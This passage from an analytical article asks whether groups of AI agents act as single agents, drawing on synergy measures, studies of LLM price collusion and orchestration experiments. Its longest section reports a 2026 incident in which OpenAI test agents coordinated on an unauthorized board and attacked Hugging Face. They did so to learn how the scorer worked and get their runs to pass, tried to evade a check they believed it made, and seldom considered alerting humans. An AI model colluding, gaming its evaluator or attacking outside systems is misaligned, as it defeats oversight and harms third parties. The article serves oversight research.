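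S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The second adds up how well each agent's guess predicts that next error on its own. A positive score is a sign of synergy, which is information the members provide only in combination.

Suppose one agent tosses a coin to choose between a high and a low guess, and a second agent makes the same guess in odd rounds and the opposite guess in even rounds. V records whether the two guesses match. Neither guess alone helps predict whether the two will match in the next round, but V predicts it perfectly. The score is 1 bit, the highest possible, although the pattern serves no purpose.

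A group can also act in unison and get a very low score. If ten agents all guess high in one round, low in the next, and so on, the group's error perfectly predicts its next error, but so does each agent's guess on its own. The score is therefore 1 − 10 = −9.

Synergy doesn't show what goal a group is pursuing. Even in the guessing game, a group that coordinated to miss the hidden number could score as high as one that coordinated to hit it. Riedl also points out that synergy arises in very simple systems and isn't evidence of sophisticated thought.

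### What the groups did

About 3.5% of the groups scored significantly above zero at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, which gives a highly significant result for every prompt. An overseer with only one swarm to test could rarely reach a conclusion from this score.

Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, meaning the information about their next guesses available only from their current guesses taken together. Synergy was significant in 37% of the groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

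Three agents' guesses, taken together, reliably helped predict the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt. Groups given this prompt also had the clearest division of roles, with some agents consistently guessing higher than others. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a loose collection of agents into an integrated group. Since this prompt told the agents to complement each other, some of the effect may just come from agents following instructions.

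The more integrated groups didn't win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents each provide separately) on its own predicted success, but groups with both did better.

### How robust the synergy is

Riedl compared the scores with those from logs shuffled in two ways. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. The other rearranged blocks of rounds, which disrupts coordination over time. Simulated agents that halved the range each time served as another baseline. The pooled whole-minus-parts scores remained above zero after correction for these baselines.

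The results for individual prompts are less stable. Riedl repeated the pairwise analysis with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two. With the range-halving agents as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy. With a simpler correction for trends over time, the groups given the other two prompts showed significant synergy and the theory-of-mind groups clearly did not. Riedl considers the first comparison stricter, but an overseer who chose the second would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which groups were coordinated.

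Results for four other models, all from 2024 or 2025, were also mixed. Pooled pairwise synergy was significant for all four. The pooled whole-minus-parts test was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or the small Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely won. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles after learning that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, so Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. All these results come from one game.

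### Pricing as one firm

The collusion index starts from a particular goal, which is the total profit of a group of sellers. It is

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the sellers' average profit. The competitive benchmark πᴺ is what they earn in a Nash equilibrium, when each sets the best price for itself given the others' prices. The monopoly benchmark πᴹ is what each would earn if a single owner set every price to maximize the total. An index of 0 means that the group earns as much as competitors would, and 1 means that it earns as much as one firm.

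*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) credits the index to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. The paper's own market has two sellers, a unit cost of $1, a competitive price of $1.473 and a monopoly price of $1.925.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed two language-model agents in a market of this kind and told each to maximize its own long-run profit. Without communicating, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. With one wording of the prompt, they earned almost as much as a monopoly would. The results held for the newer GPT-5.2. Reasoning about avoiding price wars seems to be part of the cause, because agents charged substantially more after the researchers replaced their written reasoning with text that advised avoiding price wars.

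*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and mixed the models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each among its company's cheapest, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each of eleven combinations played 20 runs of 200 rounds. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

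| Sellers | Average index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A group that mixed two companies' models came closer to monopoly profit than four copies of either model did, so copies don't necessarily act more like one firm than mixed groups do.

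The sellers did not undercut one another, although an independent seller would have had a clear reason to. If three charge the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 while each rival's falls to 0.08. A single owner of all four would never make this cut, because total profit would drop from about 0.80 to 0.58.

### How the index misleads

A low index doesn't necessarily mean that sellers are competing. The four GPT sellers charged more on average than a monopoly would and lost so many customers that their profit fell below the competitive level. Some studies, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), calculate the index from prices instead of profits. Measured that way, the GPT market scores 1.78, which is above the monopoly level, though it looks fiercely competitive on the profit-based index.

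Averages can also hide differences between runs. The DeepSeek markets averaged 0.24, but half ended near the competitive level and a quarter near monopoly profit.

A high index doesn't show that the group has a way to keep its members cooperating. In economic theory, a cartel lasts because its members punish anyone who undercuts them. After the first 30 rounds in Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%.

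Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare the other seller's response with its behavior in the original market. They trained small models to set prices and then paired each one with a copy of itself. Two pairs had the same profit index of 0.96 but responded differently to a 10% cut. The model in the first pair had trained against a rival that copied its last price. In that pair, the other seller ignored the cut, so cheating was profitable. The model in the second pair had trained against a rival that cheated, and there the other seller matched the cut in full and the cheater lost money.

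Even the second pair's enforcement was fragile. Only four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that enforced high prices in this way, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

Sellers can also reach a high index by following a rule that ignores the market. When Tran and Yu asked Qwen3-8B to set prices without any training, its price index was 1.86. Multiplying all amounts of money by ten, which doesn't change the best strategy, lowered the index to 0.98.

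A seller whose price follows a rival's isn't necessarily punishing that rival. Fish and colleagues found this pattern and took it as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu reproduced it with a model told to consider only the current round, so it had no reason to punish anyone.

Punishment isn't evidence of a single agent, because a single owner has nobody to punish. Separate agents need it because each would otherwise gain by cheating. When two shops punish price cuts by matching them, a one-day sale at one shop lowers the price at the other. Someone who owned both shops and had to hold that sale would leave the other shop's price alone and restore the first shop's price the next day, so a one-owner model mispredicts the pair.

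### One swarm, three answers

Suppose four instances sell computing time in Lee's market, and each always charges twice its cost. With a cost of 1, each charges 2 and earns 0.20, so their collusion index is 0.99. An overseer who checked only this index would conclude they were pricing as one firm.

The causal test rejects that conclusion. Suppose customers become willing to pay 0.5 less for every seller's product. A single owner would lower the price from 2.05 to about 1.70. The four instances still charge 2 because their costs haven't changed, and their index falls to about 0.40. They follow fixed policies, so the proposition about members that never adapt implies that they can't form a non-trivial agent.

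To calculate Riedl's score, suppose the cost alternates daily between 1 and a slightly higher amount. All four prices rise and fall together, so each one predicts the next day's total as well as the current total does, and the score is 1 − 4 = −3. The table compares these instances with two other groups of four. The collusion index is for days when the cost is 1.

| Group | Acts like one owner under interventions | Whole minus parts | Collusion index |
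|---|---|---|---|
| Each charges twice its cost | No | −3 | 0.99 |
| An orchestrator sets all prices to maximize total profit | Yes | −3 | 1 |
| Each sets the best price for itself | No | −3 | 0 |

The whole-minus-parts score can't tell these groups apart, because in all of them every price follows the same cost. The index separates the competitors from the rest but barely distinguishes the fixed rule from the orchestrator. The causal test distinguishes them, but only for the goal the analyst proposed. The competitors don't maximize total profit, though some other utility function might explain their prices.

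The tests also require different kinds of access. Calculating Riedl's score requires only a log, while calculating the index's two benchmarks requires data on costs and demand. The causal test requires interventions or a model good enough to predict their effects. An operator who can copy a swarm can experiment on the copy. For agents that nobody can copy, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market or comparing price cuts across similar markets, which would give less precise results.

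## Delegation and shared work in large agent groups

An orchestrator that divides a budget to serve one objective can make a whole group act as one maximizer, whatever its members want. Most orchestrators also assign work, which is harder to control than money. In practice, the group serves the orchestrator's objective only in part, because the instructions don't cover every situation or the workers don't always follow them.

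### Where the objective leaks

Instructions leave things out. Suppose an orchestrator wants an accurate report on a company and knows the company has corrected some old filings. If the orchestrator tells a worker to summarize the three most relevant filings but doesn't mention the corrections, the worker can follow the instruction perfectly and still put wrong figures in the report.

Workers also see only part of the situation. Suppose one worker checks whether a data source is reliable and another decides whether to use it. Using a reliable source is worth 10, using an unreliable one is worth −10, and leaving it out is worth 4. Half the sources are reliable. If the first worker's finding reaches the second, the second uses only the reliable sources, and the group averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. If the finding gets lost, the second worker does best to leave out every source, which gets the group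 4, because using every source would average 0.

Both workers have the same objective and do the best they can with what they know. But someone who read the first worker's log would see the group find a reliable source and then take 4 when it could have had 10. A group can therefore look incoherent just because information doesn't reach the member that needs it.

Errors spread too. If a job has ten steps, each worker gets its step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. An orchestrator that catches and fixes 80% of the mistakes raises this to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as the workers may miss the same mistakes they do. If it catches only 20% of the mistakes, the success rate is 66%. An orchestrator can also make mistakes, and an error in its plan reaches every worker.

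### One orchestrator or many peers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organizing small teams of agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and organization, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

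In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and the workers report only to it. In a decentralized team, all the agents can message each other, and they debate until they agree. Independent agents don't communicate, and the system joins their answers without a vote. The last three columns show how much better or worse each team did than a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's score | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
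|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Whether a task could be split mattered more than whether the team had an orchestrator. In financial analysis, one worker could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In planning tasks, the steps had to happen in order. A single agent crafted a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, though only the crafting job was necessary, and spent its budget on messages about the task.

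Decentralized teams beat centralized ones on three of the five tasks in the table, so putting one agent in charge doesn't reliably make a group better at its objective. On a sixth set of tasks, done at a command line, centralized teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also used the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Their measure was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. The measure didn't significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams, and the share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The lower figure for centralized teams is therefore only weak evidence that an orchestrator keeps errors from spreading. The teams also had at most four agents, and newer models may coordinate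 better.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) proposes dividing a team's performance by the best that a single agent could achieve with the same resources. A ratio above 1 means the agents gain from working together, not just from more computing power. If we treat the single agents in the table as the best possible, centralized teams score 0.631/0.349 ≈ 1.8 on financial analysis and 0.282/0.568 ≈ 0.5 on planning.

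Neither number measures coherence. The planning teams had one objective and pursued it badly, while a group of agents with separate goals could score well above 1 if they found it useful to cooperate. In the largest known case of agents organizing themselves, the members also achieved a lot together, but it isn't clear that they had one goal.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave each agent its own task and meant them to work alone. About 1,200 of them found each other on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI hadn't put any agent in charge, so any organization the group had came from the agents themselves.

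*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of that organization. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

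Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They wanted a general method for getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

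One agent became the main coordinator of these projects. It took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task and less budget left, and decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

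This agent was influential, but unlike the orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it couldn't make others obey. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and this one seems to have lost interest once the attack turned up nothing useful for its own plans.

### Signs of a single goal

During the attack, the agents specialized in different parts of the work, and coordinators sent newcomers to the parts that needed help. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and objecting to a plan. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared piece of work stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown and took over when no one objected. When the missing agent came back, it thanked the teammate and left it in charge.

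Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs and produce information useful only to the remaining agents. Several projects needed such experiments, and some of the volunteers' runs ended early because of them.

Of 533 agents that were active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding by leaving the shared work to others and concentrating on their own tasks. None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

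Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, describe the group as a "complex society" with a group identity, its own dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. They also say that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently on a par with instructions from a developer. This is a strong claim about how organized the agents were, but such organization doesn't make them a single agent, since human societies also have identities, dialects and hierarchies, and their members still want different things.

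### Signs of separate goals

OpenAI scored every agent on its own task. Agents tended to prefer work that would also help with that task, and a few ignored the shared projects and worked only on their own tasks. Even two agents with identical tasks had reason to compete if each aimed only to get its own run to pass.

The volunteers also needed persuading. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told the agent it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that it did. If both agents had wanted only what was best for the group, explaining the benefits would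 have been enough. Appeals to a promise make more sense between agents whose interests differ. In rare cases, agents also made explicit trades, each offering to run something for the other.

The sacrifices are weaker evidence of a shared goal than they look, because many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or three extra passes on average. An agent that cared about every agent equally would accept certain failure in exchange, even if it were otherwise sure to pass. An agent that cared about each of the others only a hundredth as much as itself would value the three passes at 0.03, so it would volunteer only if its own chance of passing was below 3%. Either kind of agent could have reasoned like the one that still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its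 chance, but agreed on the grounds that "our own utility maybe already near zero".

The revealing cases are agents that still had something to lose. Agent 49903 came up with one of the risky experiments, and other agents tried it. When its own turn came, it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result, so it called the experiment off. It also thought the evidence on the board was already good enough, which might have led a group-minded agent to stop too, but the risk it weighed was to its own task.

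Unlike a committee's vetoes, the group's rules didn't bind anyone. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a request to wait. Another announced a risky plan, gave everyone about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. A third asked others to leave its work alone, but someone overwrote it. Some objections did work. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a stranger for access to some data, another objected and the first dropped the idea. The failures are only modest evidence of separate goals, because agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way when thousands of messages are arriving.

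One agent considered the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another continued but avoided steps it thought could do serious damage. If the group had a single goal, at least these two agents didn't fully share it.

The attack also faded after its coordinators disappeared. Early on July 12, many runs ended at the same moment, probably because something outside the group stopped them. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators' classifier ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Activity dropped sharply, and nobody rebuilt the effort on the same scale. A group with a firm goal might have replaced its leaders, but this group had also lost many ordinary members, and the attack hadn't produced what they were looking for, so a single sensible agent might have given up too.

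### Three explanations

One explanation is that the board turned its users into a collective agent with a goal of its own. This would explain the division of labor and the sacrifices, but it fits less well with the pressure, the trades and the agent that protected its own result. The formal tests of collective agency also require evidence of how a group responds when someone changes its circumstances, and the logs mostly record a single course of events.

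Another possibility is that the agents had separate goals that happened to overlap. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents there were therefore stuck in the same way, and a general method of passing would have helped them all. The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack fit this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

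Free-riding is the usual objection to this kind of explanation, but it is attractive only to an agent that has something better to do. With 700 agents at work, one agent's contribution hardly changes its own chance of passing, so a selfish agent with a better option should leave the work to the rest. An agent with an impossible task and days of budget left gave up very little by joining in.

The overlap explains less well why agents helped when they had nothing to gain. Some built tools for other agents' tasks, and some passed on what they knew just before their runs ended. A trained habit of helping explains these cases better. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Its investigation found that, in rare cases during training, agents also began to collaborate through improvised channels, and that training then reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behavior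 arose because the models generalized from the official tool. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

A habit would explain why agents often took jobs from the board without considering whether it would help them, and why they followed assignments from agents with no authority over them. The evidence for this habit comes from OpenAI's own review of its training records. OpenAI didn't report training a similar model without the collaboration tool, so it is still only a plausible guess that training with the tool caused the habit.

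These explanations are partly compatible, since a strong enough habit of helping could turn separate agents into a collective one. In this incident, though, the agents' overlapping goals explain what they worked on, and the habit explains most of the help that the overlap doesn't. Assuming a collective agent as well explains little of what remains, and it makes the reluctance and bargaining harder to understand.

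### What would tell them apart

As Perrault and Wilder warned, different motives can produce the same behavior. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to run a copy of the group on harmless tasks in a sealed environment and change one thing at a time.

| Change | One collective agent | Overlapping goals | Habit of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared project can no longer help one agent's own task | It keeps working on the project | It leaves | It keeps helping |
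| A peer asks for help that does nothing for the project | It declines | It declines | It helps |
| An agent learns that it can probably pass by working alone | It still takes risks that help the others more | It works alone | It still helps when asked |
| The coordinators stop and everyone else keeps running | Others take over | Agents continue where it helps them | Work slows as requests dry up |

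The first two changes are enough to distinguish all three explanations, if agents respond as cleanly as assumed in the table. Real agents may have a bit of each motive, so the experiment would have to measure how often they help and how much they give up.

An analyst could answer part of the question from existing logs. The agents often wrote down how likely they thought they were to pass, so the analyst could check whether agents that expected to pass volunteered for risky experiments as often as those that thought they had failed. The analyst could also compare agents with solvable tasks to agents with impossible ones. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to end up on the board if its task was harder or it had reasoned for longer, but this doesn't show how it behaved once there.

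Running the experiment on the original research model would require OpenAI's help. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and ended its own researchers' access to it.

### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential details. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by what they wrote.

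Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board or taken part in the attack. The figure of over 90% joining therefore describes agents that were already cooperating, and it doesn't show what a typical agent would do. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were only 6% of them. The transcripts can't show how many of the rest would have joined if they had found the board.

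Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which would make the group look more like a single agent than it was. They also can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They didn't check the classification of motives in detail, and their estimate that one agent sent 10% of the assignments combines two ways of counting.

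The broad outline doesn't depend on these details. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks and no appointed leader organized an attack that lasted for days, even though some of them bargained, broke the group's rules or looked after themselves. Large coordinated harm therefore did not require a fully coherent group. An overseer who looks only for a single goal behind the group's behavior could miss the ordinary conditions that made this attack possible: many agents stuck on the same problem, a way to reach each other and a readiness to help. The overseer can change any of these conditions without first deciding whether the group acts as a single agent.
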